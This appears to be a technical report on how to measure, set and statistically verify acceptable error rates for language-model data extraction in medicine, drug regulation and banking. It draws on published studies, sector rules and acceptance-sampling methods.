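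Having experts settle disagreements helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. In *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring*, models and doctors scored how seriously patients were affected by other illnesses. The scores differed for about a quarter of records, and in roughly a third of those the model had identified an illness that the human consensus missed or misclassified. In *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, two independent reviewers built the reference standard and an expert resolved their disagreements. Auditors still corrected about a third of the "data sharing" labels they examined, mostly because people had understood the definition differently. Where the definition is vague, adding reviewers may produce a consensus that is still wrong.

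Extraction errors can go uncounted when reference values are missing. In *A Secure, Scalable Large Language Model–Based System (CIDER)*, Posta, Figler and colleagues (2026) compared a model's output with a cancer database that experts had filled in by hand from 2,073 Hungarian pathology reports. The database had no tumour stage for 1,136 of the reports. The model supplied a stage for 713 of these, but nobody checked those values and the researchers left them out of the accuracy figures. The published accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the model recovered these stages from the reports or invented them.

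Other ways of building a reference also have weaknesses. For real documents, Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues ran several extraction systems, accepted the values that all of them returned, and had a reviewer settle the rest. This saves much labour, but a mistake that every system makes ends up in the reference. For their long lists, they generated the documents from known data, so the values are exact, but the test pages do not come from real organisations.

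### Measured error rates

| Study | Documents | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 synthetic documents, made difficult on purpose | GPT-6 Astra; Claude Opus 5.5 | F1 of 96.3% and 93.1% |
| Posta and colleagues | 2,073 pathology reports | Qwen3-VL-32B | From 99.5% correct for sex to 78.1% for tumour size |
| Fisher and colleagues | Clinical notes of 25 patients | GPT-5 | 98% correct |
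| Young and colleagues | 67 clinical trial records | Four models from 2025 | 93.7% to 98.9% correct |
| *Who Fails Where?* | Ultrasound reports | gpt-oss-20b | 97.3% correct for dates, 92.7% for numbers, lower for text and categories |
| Ferguson and colleagues | Ten credit agreements | GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models | 81% to 87% of fields passed |

The results are not directly comparable because the documents, fields and scoring rules all differ. Only *ExtractBench Pro* tested models close to current. Its researchers kept adding difficulties to the documents until most of their trial systems failed, so its error rates are probably higher than a bank would see on standard forms. The researchers also work for a company that sells one of the tested products.

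Even so, systems do much worse on whole documents than on individual fields. No system got more than 61 of the 100 documents entirely right. Claude Opus 5.5 got 61 and GPT-6 Astra got 59, although GPT-6 Astra had the higher average F1, so the choice of measure can change which system looks best. The published scores allow three hours per document. With a 30-minute limit, Claude Opus 5.5 would have got 51 entirely right.

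Fisher and colleagues report 98% accuracy, based on about 550 values, of which 12 were wrong. Their reviewers saw the model's answer before judging it, which makes errors easier to overlook. Most of the fields were yes-or-no questions, and some of the conditions were probably rare. A system that always answered "no" would score well on a rare condition without finding a single case. Unlike overall accuracy, precision and recall for each field would reveal this.

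The credit agreements are the closest match to the bank's loans, but the evidence is limited because the test covered 130 fields and used models that newer ones have replaced. Still, the results suggest that nobody should assume a 1% error rate on long contracts without measuring it.

### Simple facts and values that need interpretation

Accuracy varies more between fields than the averages suggest. In the public health study, which used the older Llama 3 70B, reviewers rated the extracted study objective fully accurate for 19 of 24 articles, but the outcomes measured for only one. They rated the objective good enough to use for 22 articles and the outcomes for 12. Many of the inaccuracies were therefore minor, but the extracted outcomes were still unusable for half the articles.

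Models sometimes extract dates and numbers poorly, although *Who Fails Where?* supports the view that they are good at these and bad at anything that takes judgement. In the Hungarian study, tumour size was the worst field. A pathology report may give several diameters, such as one for the whole lesion and another for its invasive part, and the model and the experts sometimes picked different ones. In the radiation oncology notes, the model matched 98% of planned treatment start dates but only 17% of the dates of one follow-up score.

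The number of plausible candidates in a document may predict extraction difficulty better than the type of value does. A pathology report usually has one surgery year, and the model got it right 98.1% of the time. A loan agreement has a signing date, an effective date, several payment dates and perhaps two maturity dates. Defining precisely which date the bank wants could help as much as using a better model.

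Some apparent errors of interpretation are differences in detail. When the Hungarian database recorded "adenocarcinoma", a broad class of cancer, and the model answered "pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma", the answer counted as a mismatch. The 87.5% accuracy for tumour type therefore understates how often the model was right, though such an entry would still need correcting in a database that requires a fixed list of terms.

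### Whether the same document gives the same answer twice

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a second run on the same document can give a different value. Simmons and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the amount of randomness, close to zero and ran each extraction ten times, for 116 fields from 16 articles. On average, the most common answer appeared in 7.1 of the ten runs. The average was 9.4 for study design and 5.5 for outcomes. Some answers differed only in wording, because the model wrote short passages and any change of phrase counted as a different answer. Others differed in facts, such as the number of participants.

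Posta and colleagues found much less variation. Over three runs at a low temperature, the accuracy of each field changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, if at all. It fell only slightly even at a very high temperature of 2.0. Their model was newer, and it had to return short values in a fixed format, which limits how much the output can vary. But steady accuracy is weaker evidence of consistency than identical output, because a system could get 78% of tumour sizes right in every run and still get different patients wrong each time.

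Running the model several times and taking the majority answer, as Nachbar and colleagues did with five outputs per note, can reduce random errors, but it doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake every time. *ExtractBench Pro* and the comparison of trial records both used a single run per document, so small differences between systems may be due to chance.

### How often people make mistakes

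Garza and colleagues pooled the error rates that 93 papers reported for clinical data, after removing a few outliers. They compared four ways of entering data into a database. In record abstraction, a person reads a medical record and decides what to enter. In single entry, one person types in the data from a completed form, and in double entry, two people type it in independently and a third resolves any differences. Optical scanning uses software to read the form.

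| Method | Pooled field error rate | 20-field records with an error, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Record abstraction | 6.57% | 74% |
| Optical scanning | 0.74% | 14% |
| Single entry | 0.29% | 6% |
| Double entry | 0.14% | 3% |

Record abstraction is the fairest comparison for most AI extraction, because both involve finding a value in a long document and deciding whether it is the right one, while typing up a form requires neither. A supplier that compares its model with abstraction can therefore reach the opposite conclusion from a critic who compares the same error rate with double entry. Even double entry wouldn't meet the bank's limit of 0.1% for critical fields.

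The pooled figures are only a rough guide, because the papers date from 1978 to 2008, used different counting rules, and reported abstraction error rates from 0.7% to nearly 28%. By the pooled figures, the model in the Hungarian study was more accurate than the average abstractor on four of its seven fields and less accurate on the other three. It was less accurate than single entry on all seven.

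A comparison on the same documents is more informative, and the radiation oncology study comes close to one. The model's mismatch rate was 16.2%, more than twice the staff's error rate. That model was small and is now old, but a version with nearly nine times as many parameters did worse. It matched 80% of values, compared with 83.8% for the smaller model, mainly because it filled in more fields that were empty in the reference.

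## How sectors decide what error rate is acceptable

The bank in the loan example allows errors in 0.5% of all fields and 0.1% of critical ones. It had to choose those limits itself. Few rules that apply to extracted data contain a figure, though some specify what an organisation should base its limit on.

| Basis for the limit | Where it applies | Who sets the number |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of the old process | Medicines manufacturing, under a draft EU rule | An expert in the process |
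| A fixed error rate | Clinical trials; US hospital quality data | The trial's organisers; the federal government |
| Effect on the accounts | Financial audit | The auditor |
| Risk of the decision | Evidence about drugs, under draft US guidance | The company, ideally after talking to the regulator |
| Reasonable or declared performance | US lawsuits; high-risk AI in the EU; bank models | The parties and the judge; the provider; the bank |

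### At least as good as the old process

The draft Annex 22 on AI in medicines manufacturing ties the acceptable error rate to past performance. A firm first picks measures that suit the task, such as precision or F1. Under section 4.2, an expert in the process then defines the acceptance criteria, and the firm approves them before testing starts. This order stops anyone from setting the target to match the result. If the model misses a criterion, PIC/S expects the firm to document, investigate and justify the failure.

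Section 4.3 of the draft, "No decrease", requires the criteria to be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces, so the firm needs to know how well that process performed. The draft would keep language models out of critical manufacturing work, but firms may apply its principles to less critical uses. The comparison makes sense for extraction in any sector. A company that has accepted its clerks' mistakes for years has no obvious reason to reject a system that makes fewer mistakes of the same kind. The rule also prevents a company from accepting lower accuracy to cut costs without admitting it.

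Drapeau (2026) argues in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that most organisations have never measured the error rate of their human process, so almost none have the baseline that section 4.3 requires. Drapeau cites no survey, but the claim is plausible because firms had little reason to measure human error before they considered automating the work. Using a published figure instead would not help much, because reported error rates for record abstraction vary widely.

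The obvious remedy is to measure the old process's error rate before switching it off. The firm draws a sample of records that clerks completed, has experts check them against the source documents, and counts errors by the same rules it will apply to the model. It can still do this after the clerks have moved to other work if it kept the documents and the original entries. If it kept only the corrected entries, the clerks will look more accurate than they were.

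A firm without usable old records can have clerks and the model extract data from the same new documents, without seeing each other's answers, and have experts settle the disagreements. The experts should also check some values on which the two agree, since both can be wrong. Clerks who know about the test will probably take more care than usual, which would make the baseline error rate lower than the old process's normal rate.

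Even a good baseline can mislead a firm that compares only averages. Suppose the bank measures its clerks' errors and finds that they concentrated on the three critical fields and were careless with the rest.

| | Clerks | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong critical values, of 30,000 | 60 (0.2%) | 300 (1%) |
| Wrong other values, of 170,000 | 2,040 (1.2%) | 1,700 (1%) |
| All wrong values, of 200,000 | 2,100 (1.05%) | 2,000 (1%) |

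The model makes fewer errors than the clerks overall but five times as many critical ones. Annex 22 allows different criteria for subgroups such as defect types or factory sites, and a bank could likewise set separate criteria for critical fields, scanned files or foreign-language contracts. The draft permits this but does not require it, so a firm that sets a single overall criterion could satisfy section 4.3 with the figures above.

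The comparison also sets a low standard if the baseline is poor. For example, a model with an error rate of 7% would pass if compared with the hospital staff in the study by Nachbar and colleagues. A bank that wants to extract a covenant nobody ever recorded has no earlier process to use as a baseline.

### Fixed error rates

Clinical data managers often use a fixed error limit that doesn't depend on the old process. *Measuring Data Quality* (2023), a chapter of the Society for Clinical Data Management's guide to good practice, lists common limits in errors per 10,000 fields. These limits would work out as follows for the bank's loans.

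| Fields | Errors per 10,000 fields | As a percentage | Wrong values allowed in the loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 0.5% | 1,000 of 200,000 |
| Critical | 0 to 10 | 0 to 0.1% | 0 to 30 of 30,000 |
| Noncritical | 20 to 100 | 0.2% to 1% | 340 to 1,700 of 170,000 |

These are old customs; the society last revised the text in 2008 and republished it in 2023. According to the chapter, US federal rules set no minimum quality for trial data and the industry has no common standard, so each organisation chooses its own level. The chapter says every trial should still define acceptable error rates for its critical variables, the main measures of safety and effectiveness, and recommends checking all of those values instead of a sample.

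The limits were also meant for an easier job, entering completed case report forms into a database, which is mostly typing. Extracting data from medical notes is closer to record abstraction, where the pooled human error rate is about 13 times the overall limit. A hospital that holds a model to 50 errors per 10,000 fields is therefore setting a much stricter standard than people have usually met. That may be right for critical fields, but the hospital should know how strict the standard is. Meeting the limit can also give false assurance, because a database can match the forms perfectly while the forms misreport the notes.

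Whether data meets a fixed error limit depends partly on which fields are counted. *Measuring Data Quality* describes two laboratory data vendors who inspect the same database and both find 10 errors. One includes fields that the software fills in by default, such as the protocol number, and divides by 100,000 fields. The other excludes them and divides by 50,000, so its error rate is twice as high. An extraction supplier could similarly lower its reported error rate by counting correctly empty fields or adding easy fields to the schema. A contract that specifies a 0.5% limit should therefore also specify which fields to include in the denominator.

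US hospitals report measures of the quality of their care to Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, and much of the data comes from staff reading patients' charts. Each year Medicare's agency selects some hospitals, and a contractor extracts the data again from a sample of their charts. The agency sets the pass mark for this chart-based data at a score of 75%. To allow for sampling error, it passes a hospital if the upper end of the confidence interval around its score reaches 75%. A hospital that fails loses a quarter of that year's increase in its Medicare payment rates.

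A 75% pass mark can't be compared directly with 50 errors in 10,000 because the two numbers count different things. The hospital score depends on whether the hospital and the contractor reach the same result for a patient on a whole measure, such as whether a patient with sepsis received the right care in time. Suppose that result depends on 20 fields, that an error in any of them changes it, and that errors are independent. Agreement of 75% would then require each field to be right about 98.6% of the time (0.986²⁰ ≈ 0.75), which is a field error rate of about 1.4%. In practice, many errors leave the result unchanged, so a hospital could pass with a higher field error rate.

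The hospital rule guards against data too poor for meaningful comparisons between hospitals. It offers little protection to an individual patient, and its 75% threshold is unsuitable for a database in which each value matters by itself. An outsider can check a fixed limit without understanding the business, but such a limit counts a misspelt street and a wrong dose as one error each unless someone has first sorted the fields by importance. *Measuring Data Quality* acknowledges this weakness and cites the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, which defined good data as data that support the same conclusions as error-free data would.

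### Effect on the accounts

Financial auditors judge errors in company accounts by their materiality. An error is material if it could reasonably influence the decisions that investors, lenders and others make using the accounts. The auditor sets a materiality threshold for the accounts as a whole, often starting from 5% of pre-tax profit. The auditor then works to a lower threshold, called performance materiality, to allow for undetected errors and for small errors that add up.

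Suppose the bank earns €40 million before tax, and its auditor sets materiality at €2 million and performance materiality at €1.5 million. The bank calculates its interest income from the extracted rates. On a €50 million loan, the model reads an interest rate of 4.5% as 9.5%. That one wrong digit overstates the year's income by €2.5 million, which is material by itself. The model also misspells the names of a hundred other borrowers, which doesn't affect income. Measured by field error rate, the names look a hundred times worse, because they make up 0.05% of the 200,000 values and the wrong interest rate makes up 0.0005%.

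Both mistakes fall well within the bank's error limits, which allow 30 wrong critical values. The rate on the €50 million loan could be one of them. A limit on the number of errors can't prevent this, because it gives every loan the same weight.

A materiality threshold can also allow many errors. Suppose the typical loan is €500,000 and a wrong interest rate is typically off by two percentage points, which changes income by €10,000 a year. If every wrong rate is too high, 150 errors, or 1.5% of the 10,000 rates, are enough to reach performance materiality of €1.5 million. If errors are equally likely to be too high or too low, they largely cancel out, and their net effect grows with the square root of their number. Even with 5,625 wrong rates, the net effect would then stay below €1.5 million about 95% of the time.

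An auditor who noticed that more than half the interest rates in a database were wrong would stop relying on it. But the arithmetic shows that the direction of the errors can matter more than their number. A model that always takes the default rate from a contract instead of the normal rate does more harm to the accounts than one that misreads digits at random, even if both have the same field error rate. The bank should therefore test whether its errors tend in one direction, which none of the clinical limits measures.

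Whether an error is acceptable depends on its consequences as well as its size. In Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99 (1999), the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned companies against relying on a 5% threshold alone to judge whether a misstatement is material. A small misstatement can be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit or hides a breach of a loan covenant. Similarly, a misspelt name can make one borrower look like two, so the bank could miss that it has lent too much to a single customer.

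Materiality protects the people who read the accounts, and most of the borrowers in the loan file don't read them. If an extraction error leads the bank to charge a small company the wrong rate, the company may be in serious trouble even though the bank's accounts remain fairly stated. The threshold also rises with profit, so a bank ten times as large could ignore the error on the €50 million loan. For medical records or safety reports, an organisation would have to measure harm by something other than money.

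### The model's influence and the cost of a wrong decision

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed such a measure for data about drugs. Its draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025), covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery and office tasks such as drafting a submission, as long as they don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of studies. Its examples of covered uses include processing reports of side effects.

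Under the draft, a company rates model influence and decision consequence separately. Model influence is how much the model's output counts compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is the severity and probability of a bad outcome from a wrong decision. Together they make up the model risk, and the higher the risk, the stricter the acceptance criteria should be.

The FDA illustrates this with two invented drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model's output alone determines which trial participants may go home after a dose and which must stay for 24 hours of monitoring. Influence and consequence are both high, so the model risk is high. Drug B comes in vials, and a model checks the fill level in photographs of every vial. A wrong fill level could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in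 a sample from each batch, which makes the model's influence low and the model risk medium.

The framework has seven steps. The right-hand column applies them to a hypothetical company that tests a blood thinner and uses a language model to extract bleeding events from hospital notes.

| Step | In the example |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the question | Does the drug cause more serious bleeding than the standard treatment? |
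| 2. Define the model's role and scope | The model extracts each event and its date; trial doctors also report bleeding themselves |
| 3. Assess the model risk | High consequence; influence depends on how much the doctors' reports would catch |
| 4. Plan how to show that the output is credible | Choose test notes, measures and acceptance criteria, with a strict limit on missed events |
| 5. Carry out the plan | Run the test |
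| 6. Document the results and any departures from the plan | Report the missed and invented events, and explain any notes left out of the test |
| 7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use | Accept it, or change the model or its role |

A company whose model falls short at the last step can lower the model's influence by adding other evidence, test more rigorously or add development data, introduce controls, change the modelling approach, or reject or narrow the use. FDA encourages companies to discuss the risk rating and the plan with it before running the test. For side-effect reports on drugs already on sale, companies generally keep this kind of documentation themselves and show it to inspectors on request.

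Unlike a fixed limit, this approach allows different error limits for different uses of the same model, even when it reads the same field. If researchers use an extracted bleeding date only to find patients' notes again, an error wastes a few minutes. If they use the date to decide whether the bleeding began before or after the first dose, an error could hide a side effect of the drug.

But the draft gives no error rates, and two companies could rate the same use differently. Influence is the easier rating to get wrong. A company might claim low influence because trial doctors also report bleeding, but if the doctors fill in their reports from the model's summary, those reports aren't an independent source. Checking a sample also doesn't protect every item. Measuring some vials from each batch will probably reveal that the camera has stopped working, but it will usually miss one badly filled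 vial. Similarly, checking 50 patients' notes could expose a model that misses most bleeding events, but still leave a single missed event undiscovered.

FDA still listed the guidance as a draft in June 2026, and no final version appears to have followed. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that several senior officials who worked on AI have left, including the commissioner and the chief AI officer, which makes the pace of the agency's AI plans hard to predict.

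The idea seems to be spreading within FDA. In August 2026, the agency asked for comments on a discussion paper that rates medical devices using generative AI by how independently they act and how serious an incorrect output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-part structure but asks FDA to refine it. Most extraction software isn't a medical device, so the discussion paper is relevant to it mainly as a sign of FDA's thinking.

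### Limits that organisations set for themselves

In other sectors, the rules require only that performance be reasonable or appropriate, and someone else may later dispute the error rate an organization chose. In US civil lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents to the other, a process called discovery. Lawyers have used software to help find those documents for well over a decade. The federal rules require a reasonable inquiry and effort proportionate to the case, but they set no minimum accuracy. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a 2012 decision that approved computer-assisted review, the judge wrote that the rules don't require perfection. Three years later, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, the same judge warned against holding software to a higher standard than manual review. This is close to the "No decrease" rule, but without the duty to measure.

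Under the review protocol in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, recall of about 70% to 80% was consistent with a good review but did not by itself prove one. That recall may be tolerable for emails, because the same fact often appears in several of them. But a loan's maturity date may appear in only one document, and a database missing a quarter of its maturity dates would be useless for most purposes.

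Discovery also has a safeguard that most extraction work lacks, because the other side's lawyers want to find what is missing and can ask the judge to order another search. A borrower or a patient usually doesn't know an extracted record exists. A loose standard of reasonableness is therefore much safer in discovery than in a bank's back office.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to maintain it throughout their life. The provider must declare that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand. The Act sets no minimum figure. It leaves the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy. The standards that should fill in the details are late.

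A declared figure helps buyers compare suppliers and gives them grounds to complain if the system performs worse than the figure in its instructions. But the provider chooses the measure. It could truthfully declare a high accuracy per field and leave out the much lower share of documents without errors. It also measures accuracy on its own test documents, which may be cleaner than the buyer's scans. A lender that buys a high-risk system for payslips should therefore test the declared accuracy on its own files.

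US banks have even more freedom. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies refer to "established performance thresholds" in their model guidance but let each bank set them. If a model's results persistently fall outside those thresholds, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild it. The guidance doesn't cover generative AI, but a bank could sensibly manage an extraction system the same way. It would then set stricter thresholds for a system that feeds regulatory reports, since the agencies generally consider models that help meet regulatory requirements riskier. They also use the term "materiality" for this, meaning the model's importance to the bank rather than the size of an error in its accounts.

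A bank may relax a threshold when its model fails to meet it. To guard against this, the agencies call for "effective challenge", critical review by experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing in the bank to force a change. This can work well, but only if people inside the bank are willing to delay a project that their colleagues want. Unlike Annex 22, the guidance also lets a bank with an urgent business need use a model before validation is complete, if it limits the model's use or monitors it more closely in the meantime.

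A bank that is free to choose its acceptable error rate can still justify it with the methods other sectors use. In the loan example, the accounts would still be acceptable with 150 interest rates wrong in the same direction. The clerks got about 20 of the 10,000 rates wrong, if their critical errors were spread evenly over the three fields. The bank's limit of 0.1% allows 10 wrong rates. For ordinary loans, this limit is the easiest of the three to defend, provided the bank writes down its reasons for choosing it before the test. Even 10 errors are too many if one is in the €50 million loan, so the bank should have someone check the interest rate on every very large loan, whatever the model's error rate.

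## How testing shows that the error rate is low enough

Once the bank has written down its limits, it has to find out whether its model meets them. In practice, staff check a sample, because checking all 200,000 values against the agreements would mean doing by hand the work that the bank bought the model to do. But a sample can mislead them. The bank's model gets 1% of fields wrong, twice the general limit, yet if errors are independent, someone who checks 100 randomly picked fields has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding no errors.

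### Upper bounds and the rule of three

The error rate in a sample is only an estimate of the true rate, the share of fields that the system gets wrong across all the documents it handles. To allow for a lucky sample, testers calculate an upper confidence bound, roughly the highest true rate that is still plausible given what they found. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial*, derives the standard bound from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of errors in n independent checks. If testers find x errors, the 95% upper bound is the value of p that solves

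Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing from i = 0 to i = x.

The left side of the equation is the chance of finding x errors or fewer when the true rate is p. The solution is the upper bound on the error rate. If the true rate were higher than this bound, x errors or fewer would occur less than 5% of the time. A spreadsheet can solve the equation with the formula BETAINV(0.95, x+1, n−x). In Scholz's example, 12 errors in 1,600 trials give an observed rate of 0.75% and an upper bound of 1.21%.

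If testers find no errors, the equation becomes (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large samples this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bank therefore needs about 600 fields without an error (exactly 598) to show a rate below 0.5%, and about 3,000 (exactly 2,995) to show a rate below 0.1%. A single error among the 598 would raise the bound to 0.79%, and the model would fail.

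Other shortcuts are less safe. The usual "plus or minus" margin of error is zero when the sample contains no errors, as if the system were perfect. According to NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a handbook page from the US standards institute, such symmetrical limits may be inaccurate when failures are few. Some people instead assume that the next check would have found an error, and report a rate of 1/(n + 1) after n checks without an error. Scholz shows that this figure is an upper bound with only about 63% confidence. For rare, undesirable events, he prefers the exact binomial method to newer methods that give shorter intervals, because its true confidence never falls below the stated 95%.

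### A test that a good system can pass

The 598-field test protects the bank well. The bank's current model, with an error rate of 1%, would pass about once in 400 attempts. But the test also fails most models that meet the limit. A model with a true error rate of 0.4% would pass only 9% of the time (0.996⁵⁹⁸), and even one with a rate of 0.1% would pass only 55% of the time.

Manufacturers face the same problem when they buy parts in bulk, and they solve it with acceptance sampling. *Attribute Sampling Plans* explains that a plan consists of a sample size and an acceptance number, which is the most defects the sample may contain for the buyer to accept the lot. According to NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, the seller wants a high chance of acceptance at the acceptable quality level, the baseline that both sides have agreed on for the product. The buyer wants a very low chance of accepting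 a lot whose defect rate reaches the "lot tolerance percent defective", which is 0.5% for the bank.

Testing a larger sample and allowing some errors can satisfy both sides. The table shows the chance that a system passes under each of three plans, assuming errors are independent.

| True error rate | 598 fields, no errors allowed | 3,400 fields, up to 10 errors | 39,000 fields, up to 171 errors |
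|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 55% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.2% | 30% | 92% | over 99% |
| 0.3% | 17% | 56% | over 99% |
| 0.4% | 9% | 20% | 89% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 5% | 4% |

All three plans reject a system at the limit at least 95% of the time. Checking more fields makes a system whose error rate is below the limit more likely to pass. If the bank expects an error rate of about 0.2%, the middle plan is a sensible choice. Distinguishing 0.4% from 0.5% takes 39,000 fields, nearly a fifth of everything the bank wants to extract, so it might do better to spend the money on improving the system.

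Ready-made sampling tables can mislead a bank. The best-known tables came from US military purchasing in the Second World War and became the basis of the international standard ISO 2859. NIST explains that users first agree on an acceptable quality level. If a bank used its 0.5% error limit as that level, it would get a plan designed to accept a system with 0.5% errors most of the time.

The limit for critical fields is five times stricter, so the samples have to be about five times larger. A plan that allows up to 10 errors needs 17,000 critical values, or about 15,000 if the bank wants a conclusion only about these 30,000 values and not about future agreements. Either sample is at least half of the 30,000, so checking every value would at most double the work, and it would find the wrong values as well as count them. Sampling critical fields makes more sense for a system that will process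 hundreds of thousands of agreements.

### Errors that cluster in documents and subgroups

All these calculations assume that errors are independent, but extraction errors tend to cluster. Suppose a tester reaches 598 fields by checking all 20 fields in each of 30 agreements, and suppose the model gets every field wrong in 1% of agreements and makes no errors in the rest. The chance that the sample contains none of the bad agreements is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. A model with twice the permitted error rate would therefore usually pass a test that it should almost always fail.

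The simplest remedy is to pick 598 agreements at random and check one randomly chosen field in each. The binomial formula then works however the errors cluster, because each check comes from a different document. But this takes a lot of time, since a reviewer may have to search a contract of more than 100 pages to verify a single value. Checking several fields per agreement and adjusting for the clustering is often less work. Statisticians make this adjustment with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of fields checked per document and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same document. With 20 fields per agreement and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so 3,400 fields give the bank about as much information as 1,170 independent ones. For the middle plan in the table, the bank would need nearly 10,000 fields from about 490 agreements.

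The bank can also count agreements that contain extraction errors instead of counting individual wrong fields. If 598 agreements are extracted without an error in any field, fewer than 0.5% of agreements are likely to contain one, and the field error rate can be no higher than the agreement error rate. This test is much harder to pass, but it suits users who need the whole record to be right.

A sample that is big enough overall may still reveal little about a subgroup. If a tenth of the bank's agreements are scans, a random sample of 598 agreements will include about 60 of them. Finding no errors in one field from each of those 60 shows only that the error rate on scans is below 4.9%. To show a rate below 0.5% for scans, the bank needs 598 scanned agreements. The same applies to foreign-language contracts or any other group for which it wants to show that rate.

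Testers often take more documents from small groups than a random draw would, which is a form of stratified sampling. They then have to weight the results by each group's share of the collection. Suppose scans make up a tenth of a collection, and testers check 600 fields from scans and 600 from other files. They find 12 errors, all in the scans. The raw error rate is 1%, but the weighted estimate for the collection is 0.1 × 2%, or 0.2%. The weighted rate could meet a general limit even when the rate for scans is far above it, so testers should report both.

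### Searching for what the system missed

Missing values are harder to find than wrong ones because a reviewer who checks only the values a system returned will never see them. Lawyers have a similar problem in discovery, where software ranks documents by likely relevance and people read the top of the list. They use an elusion test to estimate how many relevant documents they have missed. In this test, which ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* describes, testers draw a random sample of the documents that nobody plans to review or hand over and count the relevant ones. The method is popular partly because relevant documents are often so rare that a sample of the whole collection would contain very few.

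For extraction, the discard pile is mainly the fields that the system left empty. Suppose the bank's model returns "not found" for 20,000 of its 200,000 fields. Staff check 600 of these against the agreements and find that 12 should have had a value. That 2% rate suggests that about 400 of the 20,000 should have had one, which is 40% of the errors that the general limit allows. A system that processes only selected pages or files needs the same check on the ones it skipped.

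An elusion test can still give false reassurance, as ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* shows with a hypothetical collection of five million documents.

| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Reviewers marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
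| Nobody read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

A lawyer who samples only the unread documents assumes the reviewers' decisions are correct and calculates recall as 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. With samples from all three groups, recall is 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%. Reviewers had read and wrongly rejected most of the missing documents.

Large gaps also occur in real cases, although the invented reviewers are unusually careless. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave compared the two methods on one regulatory matter. The elusion sample gave a recall of 100%, while an expert who judged a random sample of the whole collection, without knowing how the earlier process had classified each document, found a recall of 64%. Judges in the Uber sexual assault and Insulin Pricing litigation rejected plans to rely on an elusion sample alone and ordered samples from all three groups. Douglas Forrest,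 who wrote the article, has advised plaintiffs' lawyers in both cases and so has a side in the dispute, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic. A bank whose clerks can delete or overwrite the model's values should sample those changes as well as the fields the model left empty.

The people who judge the sample can also bias the result. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, argue that a recall estimate is valid only if the relevance judgements behind it are independent of the process under test. Lawyers often break this condition by using the same review decisions to train the software, decide when to stop and measure the result. A reviewer who knows that every document in a sample came from the discard pile will also tend to expect nothing relevant. The bank can reduce this bias by mixing empty fields with filled ones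 and hiding the model's answers until the reviewer has written down the value from the page.

### What draft Annex 22 asks of test data

Sections 5 to 7 of draft Annex 22, on AI in medicines manufacturing, would require much of this. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting of European medicines regulators, give early 2027 as the planned publication date for the final version. The draft is one of the more detailed official descriptions of a sound test, and little in these sections is specific to medicines.

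Under section 5, test data must represent the full range of inputs that the system will receive in use, including rare ones, and every subgroup must be large enough for adequate statistical confidence. PIC/S also wants a very high degree of correctness in the reference values, for example through independent verification by several experts. This matters more when the error limit is stricter, because a few mistakes in the reference values, or just one in the 598-field test, can make a good system fail.

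The other rules in section 5 keep firms from making the test too easy. The firm must specify in advance how it will prepare the test data, and explain why this matches normal use. If a tester straightens crooked scans by hand and the bank won't do so in normal use, the test doesn't measure the system the bank will have. The firm must also justify every document it leaves out. Excluding an unreadable fax may be fair if clerks will handle such files themselves, but not if the model will receive them in normal use. PIC/S discourages AI-generated test data and asks for a full justification if a firm uses it.

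Section 6 requires the test data to be independent, meaning that the developers have not used it to build, train or adjust the model. A firm can collect the test data after development ends, or set it aside before training starts and restrict access to it. In the second case, the developers must never have had access, the system must log who opens or changes the files, and no copies may exist elsewhere. Staff who have seen the test data should not take part in training the model. If a firm is too small to exclude them, they may take part only alongside a colleague who hasn't seen the data.

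Writing a language model's prompt counts as development for this purpose, although the draft doesn't mention prompts. If a team finds errors in 50 agreements and rewrites the prompt until the errors disappear, the result on those 50 shows only how well the prompt fits them. The team needs new agreements for the final test.

PIC/S also requires a record of which data a firm used for testing, when, and how many times. Without this record, a supplier could repeat a test until its system passed and report only the pass. A system with a true error rate of exactly 0.5% has a 5% chance of passing one test at 95% confidence. If its supplier tests it ten times on new samples, the chance of at least one pass is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). An auditor who sees only the successful report can't tell whether the system passed on the first test or after several failures.

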